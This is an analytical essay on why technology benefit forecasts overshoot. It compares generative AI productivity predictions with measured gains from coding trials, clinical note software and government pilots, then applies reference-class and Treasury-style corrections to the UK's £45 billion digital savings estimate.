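Suppose 30 analysts independently forecast the size of a market that will be worth $1 billion. Their forecasts are unbiased, with a standard deviation of $300 million. If the press reports only the three highest, those will average about $1.5 billion. Anyone who later checks the published forecasts will find them about 50% too high, even though the analysts were right on average. This kind of selection can also exaggerate frightening forecasts, and may have done so for the job losses that people expected from robots in the 1980s.

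The attention effect can also change the forecasts people make. An analyst who has seen only the published figures may take $1.5 billion as the typical estimate and move their own toward it, and one who wants press coverage has a reason to forecast even more.

To measure how much attention affects which forecasts people remember, researchers would have to compare the well-known forecasts with a complete set from the same period. The robot forecasts that the Hunts collected allow something close to this comparison. Attention can explain why people remember the prediction of 1.5 million robot technicians, but not why even the Hunts' own cautious minimum was too high.

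### What would make forecasts better

How to improve a forecast depends on which of the three main causes made it too high. If the cause is the planning fallacy, experience should help only when forecasters apply their records to the new project, since Buehler and colleagues' students knew that they usually finished late but were still optimistic. Paying forecasters for accuracy may not help much either. Students who were told that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic as the others. However, no money was at stake, and a paid forecaster might take the trouble to look up old projects.

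If forecasters are misrepresenting the benefits, their forecasts should improve quickly once they are rewarded for accuracy, because they already know their estimates are too high. Experience would not make the forecasts more accurate, though it might teach forecasters how much they can exaggerate without consequences. Flyvbjerg and Bester recommend rewarding forecasters for accurate estimates and punishing them for inaccurate ones.

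More honest, harder-working or better-paid forecasters should not reduce the optimizer's curse as long as buyers take the highest estimate at face value. More precise forecasts reduce it, and buyers who know how similar projects turned out can correct for it themselves.

Construction forecasts got no better between 1927 and 2013, which counts against the idea that planners learn from their mistakes. The lack of improvement doesn't distinguish between the three causes, because most planners had neither a good record of past projects nor much to lose from a bad forecast. The Australian tunnel cases gave traffic forecasters something to lose, but the first decisions came in 2015, two years after Flyvbjerg and Bester's data end. If toll-road forecasts have become much more accurate since then, misrepresentation was probably a large part of the problem, but if they have only become lower, forecasters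 may just be afraid of being sued.

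## Generative AI forecasts and measured gains so far

Most of the big forecasts for generative AI cover periods that end in the 2030s, so nobody can yet check them against outcomes, as Flyvbjerg and Bester did for roads and railways. But anyone can inspect the forecasts' arithmetic and compare them with the trials, company surveys and national statistics that had accumulated over about three years by late 2026.

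### The forecasts of 2023 and 2024

In March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, economists at Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI could add almost 1.5 percentage points a year to American labor productivity growth. The gain would last for ten years after companies had widely adopted the technology. That June, the consultancy McKinsey estimated that 63 uses of generative AI could together be worth $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year. It expected the technology to add 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to labor productivity growth through 2040.

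Daron Acemoglu, the MIT economist who co-wrote the studies of robots and American jobs, published a much lower forecast in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by roughly those tasks' share of the economy multiplied by the share of their cost that it saves. Acemoglu filled in the numbers as follows:

1. AI could affect tasks that make up about 19.9% of the economy.
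2. Companies would find it profitable to use AI for about 23% of those tasks within ten years, and 19.9% × 23% is about 4.6%.
3. AI would cut the labor cost of those tasks by about 27%, the average from two early experiments, one on professional writing and one on customer support.
4. Labor is a little over half of what the tasks cost, so the total cost falls by about 14.4%.

Acemoglu's estimate of the gain in total factor productivity is 4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07 points a year. Goldman's forecast adds up to about 15%, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable because Goldman's is for labor productivity, which also rises when workers get more equipment. Even after allowing for extra investment, Acemoglu expected GDP to gain little more than 1%.

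Most of the difference comes from the share of tasks each forecast expected AI to automate. Goldman's economists expected AI to automate about a quarter of all work, more than five times Acemoglu's 4.6%. Acemoglu took the 23% from a study that estimated the share of computer vision tasks worth automating at the prices of the time. Prices have since fallen a long way. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, cites an estimate that better algorithms alone make models three times more efficient every year.

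The table shows how much each input matters. The more hopeful values are invented.

| Change to Acemoglu's inputs | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | 0.66% |
| AI affects 60% of the economy's tasks, not 19.9% | 2.0% |
| Companies profitably automate 80% of those, not 23% | 2.3% |
| Labor savings are 40%, not 27% | 1.0% |
| All three | 10.3% |

None of the three changes is extreme, and together they multiply the forecast by almost 16. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with their own inputs in 2024 and got a central estimate of 0.68 points a year, about as much in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two papers and attributes their disagreement to the inputs. The formula covers only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it has no term for scientific discoveries or new products.

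In June 2024, Goldman economist Joseph Briggs lowered the US figure to a 9% rise in productivity over the next decade, a period that would include the slow years before wide adoption. In the same publication, Jim Covello, Goldman's head of equity research, doubted that spending on AI would pay off. McKinsey became more hopeful, estimating in November 2025 that AI agents and robots could be worth $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030 if companies redesigned their work around them.

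Acemoglu's forecast has hardly changed since 2024. In *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right* (2026), he expected AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work completely in the next ten years. The essay compares AI with the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95% accurate in 1997 but did little for consumers over the next twenty years because of company takeovers, a misjudged market and compatibility problems. In October 2026 Acemoglu warned against treating AI agents' ability to pursue a goal through many steps without supervision as intelligence, since plants and insects also pursue goals largely on their own. The economist Joshua Gans reprinted these remarks with replies in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026). If Acemoglu is right, agents may become more independent without becoming able to run a whole job. But agents' abilities were rising quickly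 when he wrote this, so an estimate that stays near 5% needs more justification in 2026 than it did in 2024.

### Coding trials

Programmers adopted generative AI early, and researchers have tested it on them more carefully than on almost anyone else. In an early trial, programmers hired online wrote a simple web server, and those with the coding assistant GitHub Copilot took 56% less time. They underestimated the gain, guessing that Copilot had saved them about 35%.

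METR, a research group that tests AI systems, got the opposite result in more realistic conditions. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it, a realization ratio of about −0.8. Afterwards, they still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

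The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and only 44% of the developers had used the main AI tool before. Becker and colleagues cautioned that the result might not hold in other settings or for later models. Lijo (2026) reanalyzed their data in *Counting the Bandages* and estimated a slowdown of 19%, 24% or 34%, depending on the method. Because each task was done only once, with or without AI, Lijo could establish only that AI helped on between 3% and 82% of the tasks.

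METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The last two rows of the table show its results (METR, 2026).

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| 10 of them who returned | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new recruits | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR thinks the second trial understates the gain. Many developers were no longer willing to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, so the keenest users did not take part. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. If a developer has 100 hours of work, and AI would save 80% of the time on tasks that take 30 hours and 5% on the rest, the true saving is 27.5%. If the developer holds back the first group of tasks, the measured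 saving is only 5%.

By early 2026, a good experiment had become hard to run because developers didn't want to be in the group without AI. This is some evidence that AI helps, though the first trial showed that developers can be very wrong about whether it does.

Surveys and activity logs show much larger gains. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 how much AI had changed their work. The median estimates were that they worked three times as fast but produced only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Most respondents came from METR's contacts or online communities, and only about 2% of the people it e-mailed replied. METR's staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

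How much AI speeds up work can differ from how much value it adds, because AI changes which tasks people choose. A developer might spend a 40-hour week fixing bugs. With AI, the same bugs take 30 hours, and the developer uses the other 10 to build data displays that would have taken 90 hours without AI.

- On the old tasks, the developer is 40 ÷ 30, or 1.33 times, as fast.
- On the new mix of tasks, the developer is (40 + 90) ÷ 40, or 3.25 times, as fast.
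- If the displays are worth only as much as 20 hours of bug fixing, the value of the week's work has risen (40 + 20) ÷ 40, or 1.5 times.

METR (2026) showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, the gain in value lies between the speedup on tasks fixed in advance and the speedup on the work people finish with AI. Trials that fix the tasks in advance will therefore tend to understate the gain, while estimates of how long the finished work would have taken by hand will overstate it. METR (2026) used the second method on 5,305 records of work that seven of its staff did with a coding agent, and estimated that the work would have taken 1.5 to 13 times as long by hand.

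### Doctors' notes, call centers and civil servants

Software that listens to a doctor's appointment and drafts the notes allows some of the most direct comparisons of promised and realized gains. Microsoft advertised that its product, DAX Copilot, saved clinicians an average of five minutes per appointment. In one study that Lobentanzer reviews, doctors who used DAX cut their documentation time from 5.3 minutes per patient to 4.5, a saving of about 46 seconds. Doctors using a rival product, Abridge, saved 57 seconds. Divided by Microsoft's advertised five minutes, those savings give realization ratios of 0.15 and 0.19.

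If Microsoft's claimed saving of five minutes applies to doctors like these, it must include more than note-writing, perhaps time spent talking to the patient instead of typing, because five minutes is nearly all of their documentation time. The DAX users also spent more time on records after hours, so some of the work had only moved to the evening.

A randomized trial at the University of California, Los Angeles, gave 238 doctors DAX, another product called Nabla, or neither. Nabla cut the time spent on notes by 9.5%. DAX cut it by 1.7%, which could easily be chance. But doctors used the software in only about a third of appointments, and about 15% of those offered it never tried it. If Nabla made no difference in the other appointments, it saved roughly 30% of note-writing time where doctors did use it. Much of the shortfall therefore came from the scale of use, *a*, and a hospital that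 persuaded doctors to use Nabla more could perhaps have gained two or three times as much.

Doctors, like programmers, were poor judges of how much time they saved. In a study of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought their documentation time had fallen, but those who thought so had not saved measurably more time than the rest.

Customer support has produced one of the clearest gains. In a study of 5,172 support agents at a software company, an AI assistant raised productivity by 15% on average. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, note that the least skilled workers gained about 36%, while the most experienced gained hardly anything. The assistant suggested replies during customer chats, so it needed little reorganization, and agents read every suggestion before sending it. A company that forecast its savings from a pilot with new recruits would expect more than twice the average gain.

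Two parts of the British government reached different conclusions about Microsoft 365 Copilot, which drafts and summarizes office documents. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that 20,000 civil servants who tried it in late 2024 thought it saved them 26 minutes a day, about 6% of their working time. The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial with 1,000 licenses over the same months. It found that people wrote e-mails and summarized meetings faster but analyzed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately, and it found no robust evidence that the time saved was making the department more productive.

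Both evaluations can be right. The first relied on users' own estimates of the time they saved. The coding trial and the study of doctors give good reason to distrust such estimates. Even a real saving of 26 minutes, scattered over a day, may not produce extra work that a manager would notice.

### The cost of checking

The time people spend checking AI's work explains part of the gap between its performance in tests and the time it saves in an office. When OpenAI launched GDPval, a test of professional tasks, it said leading models could do them about 100 times as fast as human experts. As Lijo points out, the accompanying paper estimated that GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, sped up the work by only 1.12 to 1.39 times once an expert had reviewed the output and redone whatever failed. That saves 11% to 28% of the time, compared with the 99% implied by OpenAI's announcement. Even if GPT-5 had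 never made a mistake, reviewing its output would have limited the speedup to 3.6 times.

Lijo also models how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error in a draft and ten to fix it, and that a missed error costs 600 minutes later on. Checking then pays as long as the share of drafts with an error is above

5 ÷ (600 − 10) = 0.85%

Above that threshold, a better model makes the work faster but not more accurate, because a sensible worker checks less as the drafts improve. Cutting the error rate from 10% to 1% saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but the same number of errors slip through. Below the threshold, the worker can stop checking. But to be 95% confident that the error rate is that low, someone would first have to check about 350 drafts of the same kind and find no errors. This figure comes from the rule of three, which also applies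 to driverless miles.

Workers who trust AI too much will look more productive than they are. In the same example, someone who thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are appears to save an extra 12 minutes per task, but loses 33 minutes once the missed errors come to light. Lijo tested this by having one AI model check another's drafts. When the checker was told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked far fewer figures, and a wrong one got through in 22.5% of the drafts instead of none. People may behave differently, but management consultants showed a similar pattern in an earlier experiment. On a task that researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly, consultants with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right.

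A trial that measures only time can show a gain even if the tool causes more errors, so a manager also needs to know the error rate. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three more errors per hundred tasks, it is worth using only when the average error wastes less than 600 minutes (18 ÷ 0.03).

### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 companies in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the companies used AI, but 89% of the executives said it had not affected sales per employee over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. Those in the United States expected 2.25%, or about 0.75 percentage points a year, half the pace Goldman forecast and about eleven times the pace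 Acemoglu forecast.

The 89% figure doesn't mean that the gain was zero, because no executive could notice a 0.3% rise in sales per employee among everything else that changes sales. The respondents also used AI for only 1.5 hours a week on average, so many were judging it secondhand. But their answers show that large gains were rare.

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 American finance chiefs. The changes in revenue and employment that the finance chiefs credited to AI implied a productivity gain of about 0.6% for 2025. When asked directly about output per worker, they reported average gains of 1.7% at small companies and 2.1% at large ones, about three times as much. The gap may reflect revenue that has yet to arrive, as in the early part of a J-curve, or better quality that customers don't yet pay for. Part of it is probably optimism, given how programmers and doctors misjudged their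 own savings.

Even 0.6% is almost the whole gain that Acemoglu expected by 2034, and the companies had bought little equipment to achieve it. If the finance chiefs were right and their companies were typical, that forecast is already too low. But the finance chiefs were estimating what their revenue would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. They also credited the gains mainly to better products and to reaching more customers, and some of those customers probably came from competitors, as happened when companies bought robots.

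The first forecast to come due is that of the finance chiefs, who expected AI to raise productivity in 2026 by 1.6% at small companies and 2.4% at large ones. By November the signs were poor. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reported figures from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, showing that revenue per worker had been flat at the S&P 500 companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. Slok concluded that AI had brought them no financial return. The figures don't prove this, since revenue per worker might have fallen without AI, but it should have risen somewhat if large companies were gaining 2.4% from AI.

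Managers told Peck about obstacles much like those General Motors had with robots. One had inherited a $10 million bill for AI with no clear account of what the money had bought. Others thought they would have to redesign whole processes, and banks were holding back because they feared having to pay for an agent's mistakes. A workplace consultant said individuals at almost every company reported gains that the company couldn't find in its results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, named "the natural resistance to change within organizations" as an obstacle to its growth when it filed to sell shares to the public.

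Some companies may be losing gains from AI by laying off staff. In Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026), the business researcher Mark Ma describes an analysis of millions of employee reviews and hundreds of company announcements. Companies that announced more AI investment also announced more AI-related layoffs, and companies whose employees wrote more bitterly about AI were less productive. Ma concludes that layoffs cancel out the gains. The data are consistent with that explanation, but also with a simpler one, that struggling companies cut jobs and have unhappy staff.

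### National productivity

American productivity growth has picked up in recent years. Carollo and colleagues, who finished most of their analysis in June 2026, concluded that the pickup mostly began before generative AI spread and that AI's effect on national productivity was still small. Ma points to research that attributes the pickup to remote work rather than AI.

These statistics can't show which forecast is right. An effect as small as Acemoglu's 0.07 points a year would not be visible in them. Goldman's 1.5 points would be obvious, and it has not appeared. But Goldman's forecast covers the ten years after wide adoption, and Carollo and colleagues found that most companies were using AI lightly or not at all.

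Carollo and colleagues also describe a cost that company surveys leave out. The rush to build data centers has raised the prices of memory chips and other parts enough to push up overall inflation. People who buy computers therefore pay more, whether or not they use AI. Even so, Carollo and colleagues think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, because it is spreading, improving and prompting further inventions, as general-purpose technologies do.

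### Evidence of larger gains

Almost every measurement above is of an older AI than those on sale in late 2026. The developers in METR's first trial mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, objected that such studies lag far behind the models. The customer-support assistant was older still, and the executives' answers run only to January 2026. Expert systems and early robots changed slowly enough that a five-year-old evaluation was still somewhat useful to a buyer, but a two-year-old trial of a coding assistant is much less useful. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report for METR, found that the abilities that matter for AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

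Software companies now rely on AI for much of their code. Google's chief executive said in 2026 that AI wrote 75% of the company's new code, up from about a quarter in late 2024, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026). The payments company Stripe accepts more than 1,300 changes a week that contain no code written by a person. Neither figure measures how much the companies' output of useful software has grown. To estimate the gain more directly, Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and asked AI judges how long each contribution would have taken without AI. On 8% of their working days in the second quarter of 2026, the contributors produced more than a person could have done in 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI calls this an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less.

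Customer spending is harder to dismiss than opinions. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026. Buyers can misjudge a product, as hospitals did with Watson for Oncology, but a company that renews and enlarges a subscription has at least had a chance to try it. AI sales have done far better against expectations than expert system sales did, though the gains to most buyers remain hard to find.

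Many users pay little or nothing for generative AI, and GDP leaves out what they gain. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much money they would want to give it up for a month. From an average of $98 and about 82 million users, they estimated a benefit of $97 billion for 2024, around 0.3% of American GDP and many times what the AI companies earned from those users. Answers to such questions are imprecise. METR's technical workers said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep their AI tools, though some named more than their whole salary. But even a third of the estimated benefit would exceed the effect on measured productivity that Acemoglu's forecast implies for that year.

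The most important evidence for people who think AI differs in kind from earlier automation comes from its use in research. Carollo and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as an example of AI speeding up research. A proof has no price, so it adds nothing to GDP until somebody uses it, and Acemoglu's formula doesn't count it.

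AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, where it saw internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

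Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. The result also concerns a company that is unusually good at using AI, on work where a computer can often check the answer. Anthropic has written that Claude can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but is still much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue. Most companies have far fewer tasks with a clear specification and a quick way to check the result.

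## How to correct a benefit estimate

A department deciding whether to buy AI in late 2026 can't wait until the 2030s to see how the forecasts turn out. It can correct them now, using the record of past projects or a standard percentage, or it can buy in stages and measure as it goes.

### Reference class forecasting

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome from the recorded outcomes of similar past projects. It turns the outside view into a procedure:

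1. Choose a class of past projects, before looking at how they turned out.
2. Divide each project's realized gain by its promised gain, and sort the ratios.
3. Place the new project among them. The median is the usual choice, unless there is good evidence that the project is unusual.
4. Multiply the promised gain by that ratio.

A cautious planner can choose a different point in the distribution. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) gave British transport officials two figures for each kind of project. Adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway gives an even chance of staying within budget, and adding 57% gives an 80% chance. For benefits, the equivalent cautious choice is the ratio that four out of five past projects exceeded.

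The expert systems in Gill's follow-up can serve as a comparison group for business software. About a third of them were still thriving after five years. If systems failed at a steady rate, each met its target while it ran, and managers had promised ten years of equal annual savings, the systems would have delivered about 40% of the promised total on average.

| Place in the class | Years in use | Realization ratio |
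|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Median | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Average | 4.0 | 0.40 |
| 80th percentile | 7.3 | 0.73 |

If a new system costs £10 million at the start and its backers promise £40 million in benefits over ten years, applying the average ratio of realized to promised gains reduces the estimate to £16 million, so the system still looks worth buying. But it loses money if it lasts less than two and a half years, as 42% of systems in its class would.

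The method needs the forecasts and the results of past projects, and few organizations keep both. Its main weakness is that the correction depends on which past projects the analyst chooses as the reference class.

### The Treasury's fixed adjustments

The UK government's *The Green Book (2026)* requires British officials who want to spend public money to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits. They should base the size of each adjustment on their organization's past errors. Officials without records of those errors can use the Treasury's standard figures.

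The figures in HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias* cover only costs and time. They come from a 2002 study by the consultancy Mott MacDonald. For equipment and software development, officials start by adding 200% to the capital cost and 54% to the duration. They can reduce both additions to 10% as they deal with the usual causes of overruns, such as a poor business case.

Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend a figure for benefits. Officials with no other evidence are supposed to calculate a switching value, the point at which a proposal stops being worthwhile. In the software example, the switching value is a ratio of 0.25. The worked cases in HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) still use the old figures and adjust only capital costs.

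Guidance for local services, published by the Greater Manchester Combined Authority, does have percentages for benefits.

| Evidence for the benefit | Cut |
|---|---|
| Randomized trial in the UK | 0% |
| Randomized trial abroad | 5% |
| Independent monitoring | 10% |
| Monitoring by the people running the service | 15% |
| Secondary evidence from a similar scheme | 25% |
| Uncorroborated expert judgment | 40% |

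Old or error-prone data also increases the cut, and the weakest feature of the evidence sets its size. The percentages reflect a sensible assumption that people are more optimistic when evidence is poor, but they come without measured shortfalls to support them. An estimate from a UK trial gets no cut, although a tool can do worse in ordinary use than in a trial.

Under the same guidance, officials allow separately for slow starts and fading effects. In its example, a scheme that finds work for 100 people would be worth £4.6 million over five years if everyone started at once and kept their job. Allowing for realistic timing reduces this to £2.9 million.

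### Staged trials

Suppose software costs £100 million to install across a department, with a 40% chance of bringing £200 million in benefits and a 60% chance of bringing £50 million. Buying it at once has an expected net gain of £10 million. If a £5 million trial could reveal which case applies, the department would buy the software only if the benefits were £200 million, and the expected gain would be 0.4 × 100 − 5, or £35 million. The extra £25 million is the option value, the gain from keeping the decision open until the department knows more. A year's delay, at the Treasury's discount rate of 3.5%, would reduce this by only about £1.4 million.

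A useful trial chooses at random which offices get the tool, measures output instead of asking users how much time they saved, and sets the stopping point in advance. Even then, a good technology may do badly at first because staff are still reorganizing their work, as the productivity J-curve predicts. The software may also change before the trial ends. Keeping some offices without the tool through the later stages helps with both problems, though METR's second coding trial showed how hard it is to find people willing to work without AI.

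The *State of digital government review* (2025), from Britain's science and technology department (DSIT), found that approval rules for large digital projects require detailed specifications up front and leave little money for pilots.

### Audits and written expectations

If forecasters' pay depends on an audit that compares their forecasts with outcomes after the deadline, the pay formula affects what they predict. Suppose one technology in 50 delivers 12 times its promised gain and the rest deliver half. A forecaster who is fined in proportion to each miss does best by predicting the median ratio of realized to promised gain, 0.5. If the fine grows with the square of the miss, the best prediction is the average, 0.73. The average is more useful to a government that funds hundreds of projects, because it determines the total gain.

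Both formulas penalize forecasts that are too low as well as too high, unlike a penalty for overpromising alone. But the payment comes years later, when the forecaster may have left, and people who run a project can influence how its gains are measured.

Recording a project's expected benefits before it starts gives auditors something definite to check. Lobentanzer proposes that every AI project do this, with a baseline and in the units that will be measured later. Users and developers estimate the benefits separately. The project subtracts from these estimates the time people will spend checking the AI's work, and names the users and tasks expected to benefit. Lobentanzer's template for this, the Agentic Automation Canvas, covers time, quality, risk, cost and new abilities.

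Under these rules, Microsoft would have had to say whether its "five minutes" per appointment meant note-writing or the whole visit, and for which doctors. But a precise forecast can still be wrong. The programmers in METR's first trial gave precise forecasts and got the direction wrong. Lobentanzer doesn't test whether projects that use the canvas make better forecasts.

### Where the £45 billion came from

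In March 2025 the British prime minister, Keir Starmer, promised "£45 billion savings in efficiency" from digital reform, Pinsent Masons reported. The number comes from DSIT's review, which the consultancy Bain & Co. delivered, according to The Stack's *HMG sees “£45 billion jackpot” if it gets IT right*. The review was more careful than Starmer, putting savings and productivity benefits at over £45 billion a year, or 4–7% of public spending, if public services reached their "full potential" for digitization.

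The estimate attributes £36 billion to automating routine tasks, £6 billion to cutting fraud and £4 billion to moving services online (all rounded), according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025). Analysts studied the Civil Service and scaled up the result, which assumes that the rest of the public sector has similar work to automate. They classed 62% of the work of administrative assistants, the most junior grade, as routine, according to Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work*. The minister expected a "sizable proportion" of the gain to be money that departments could save, but did not yet know how much investment the gain would require.

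The claim has no deadline either. Another minister called the £45 billion "long-term potential benefits", and the chair of the parliamentary committee on science and technology complained in Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* about the missing time frame. Strictly speaking, this makes the claim too vague to count as a benefit forecast, so the corrections below assume ten years, the Green Book's standard period for most proposals.

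A later official estimate shows how far potential benefits can exceed the savings that users report. Global Government Forum's *UK outlines methods to quantify benefits of digital investment in government* reports that the Government Digital Service had an AI model score 1.5 million tasks from civil servants' job descriptions. The resulting estimate was £6.3 billion a year for the Civil Service, of which only £1.1 billion was lower costs. Since that £1.1 billion was 5.3% of salaries, the full £6.3 billion is about 30%. The civil servants who tried Microsoft's Copilot thought it saved them about 6% of their time.

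### The corrected range

The local-services table would cut the £45 billion estimate by 25% if the case studies behind it count as secondary evidence, or by 40% if scaling them up counts as uncorroborated judgment. The Treasury's 54% adjustment for delays would extend ten years to more than fifteen and reduce the present value by another 17%.

In the reference class of earlier AI products, four cases have both a forecast by the company or users and an outside measurement of the effect per use. The ratio of measured to forecast effect was about −0.8 for the programmers in METR's study, 0.15 for Microsoft's note-taking software, about 0.44 for Epic's first sepsis model, and 0.81 for Watson for Oncology on colon cancer. The median is about 0.3.

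| Correction | Ratio | £ billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 45 |
| Fixed cut for weak evidence | 0.60–0.75 | 27–34 |
| The same, with the Treasury's delay | 0.50–0.62 | 22–28 |
| Business software, 20th to 80th percentile | 0.10–0.73 | 5–33 (median 14) |
| Earlier AI products, middle two cases | 0.15–0.44 | 7–20 (median 13) |

The median in each class is less than a third of the official figure, but neither class is strong evidence. Gill's systems date from the 1980s. There are few AI cases, and they are well known partly because they disappointed people. Two of them measure accuracy or agreement instead of time saved, and the two that measure time have the lowest ratios.

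The £45 billion also covers thousands of separate systems. If their successes and failures were independent, the total would be close to £18 billion, which is £45 billion multiplied by the software class's average of 0.40. If they share a cause, such as an overestimate of how much routine work AI can do, the total could be anywhere in the wider range.

The government's spending plans are closer to the corrected figures. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) reports that they include almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, from all sources, not just digital ones.

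These figures all leave out the cost of the investment. Suppose officials estimated that cost at £20 billion. With a gain of £45 billion a year, the investment would pay for itself in about five months. If the Treasury's extra 200% raised the cost to £60 billion and the gain were £14 billion a year, it would take more than four years.

### Which class AI belongs to

The £45 billion could be treated as a software project because most of it would come from changing office work inside old organizations. DSIT found that 28% of central government's systems were outdated and that only 9% of major digital programs were rated very likely to succeed. These problems would slow the introduction of any software, however capable.

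Earlier AI products are a closer comparison because their output also needs checking. But they are much weaker than the systems on sale in late 2026, and Epic's second sepsis model reached the accuracy promised for the first. A buyer in 2026 could reasonably expect a ratio above 0.3.

People who think advanced AI differs in kind would compare it with general-purpose technologies such as electricity, for which the sellers' early forecasts were too low. That class has few members, and people add a technology to it only after it has succeeded. The gains from these technologies also came late. At the Treasury's discount rates, a gain that arrives 40 years late must be 3.8 times as large as promised to make up for the wait. Even the IMF's *United Kingdom* (2026), which describes a large opportunity for Britain, makes it conditional on digital infrastructure, financing, clear regulation, skills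 and open trade.

A reader who can't decide between the classes can give each one a probability. Suppose AI will deliver 0.35 of the £45 billion if it behaves like software or earlier AI, and three times the £45 billion, in present value, if it behaves like the best general-purpose technologies. With a 10% chance of the second case, the corrected estimate is £28 billion. With a 25% chance, it is about £45 billion, so the original figure needs no cut. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how likely the second case is. Three times the official figure would be 12–21% of public spending, which would require AI to do a great deal of work that officials did not classify as routine.

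Experience should gradually narrow the choice of which past technology to compare AI with. If AI behaves like ordinary software, many departments will stop using their systems within a few years. If it behaves like electricity, the gains should keep growing in the departments that reorganize.

Until it is clear which reference class fits AI, a buyer can apply every plausible one. If a proposal is worthwhile even when realized gains are 0.3 times promised gains, the buyer can go ahead without settling the question. A buyer whose proposal needs a ratio of 2 should recognize that the purchase is a bet on AI being exceptional.

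### Correcting twice

Repeating a correction that the forecaster has already made makes the estimate too low. Acemoglu's forecast of a 0.66% gain in total factor productivity already assumes that companies will automate only 23% of the tasks AI could affect. Multiplying it by 0.3 would give 0.2% and count slow adoption twice. The remedy is to check which factors a forecast already includes (the effect per use, the scale of use, upkeep and delay) and correct only for the rest. The official "full potential" figure seems to assume complete adoption, so it still needs the correction for slow adoption.

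The Treasury deals with the same problem on the cost side by shrinking the adjustment as officials remove risks. In its example, a £100 million construction project starts with a £66 million adjustment. Officials then spend £10 million to prevent a £30 million problem, which reduces the adjustment to £36 million and brings the total to £146 million. The UK government's transport guidance, *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs*, warns that some general allowance is still necessary even after planners have identified the risks well.

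Forecasters can inflate their estimates if they expect reviewers to cut them. If reviewers always cut promised benefits by 60%, a vendor who expects £10 million has a reason to promise £25 million. An honest vendor who promises £10 million is credited with only £4 million and may lose the contract. Basing the cut on each forecaster's own record reduces this incentive, if someone keeps the original forecasts as well as the corrected ones.

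### Whether corrected forecasts are more accurate

There is little direct evidence for the benefits of automation. Buehler and colleagues' experiments with students suggest that a correction can make errors balance out over many projects without making any single forecast much more precise.

In a rough check on the four AI products, correcting each forecast by the median ratio of the other three reduces the average miss from 85% of the promised gain to 62%. Three forecasts improve, but Watson's miss rises from 19% to 66%. The check favors the method because the four cases were chosen with their outcomes already known.

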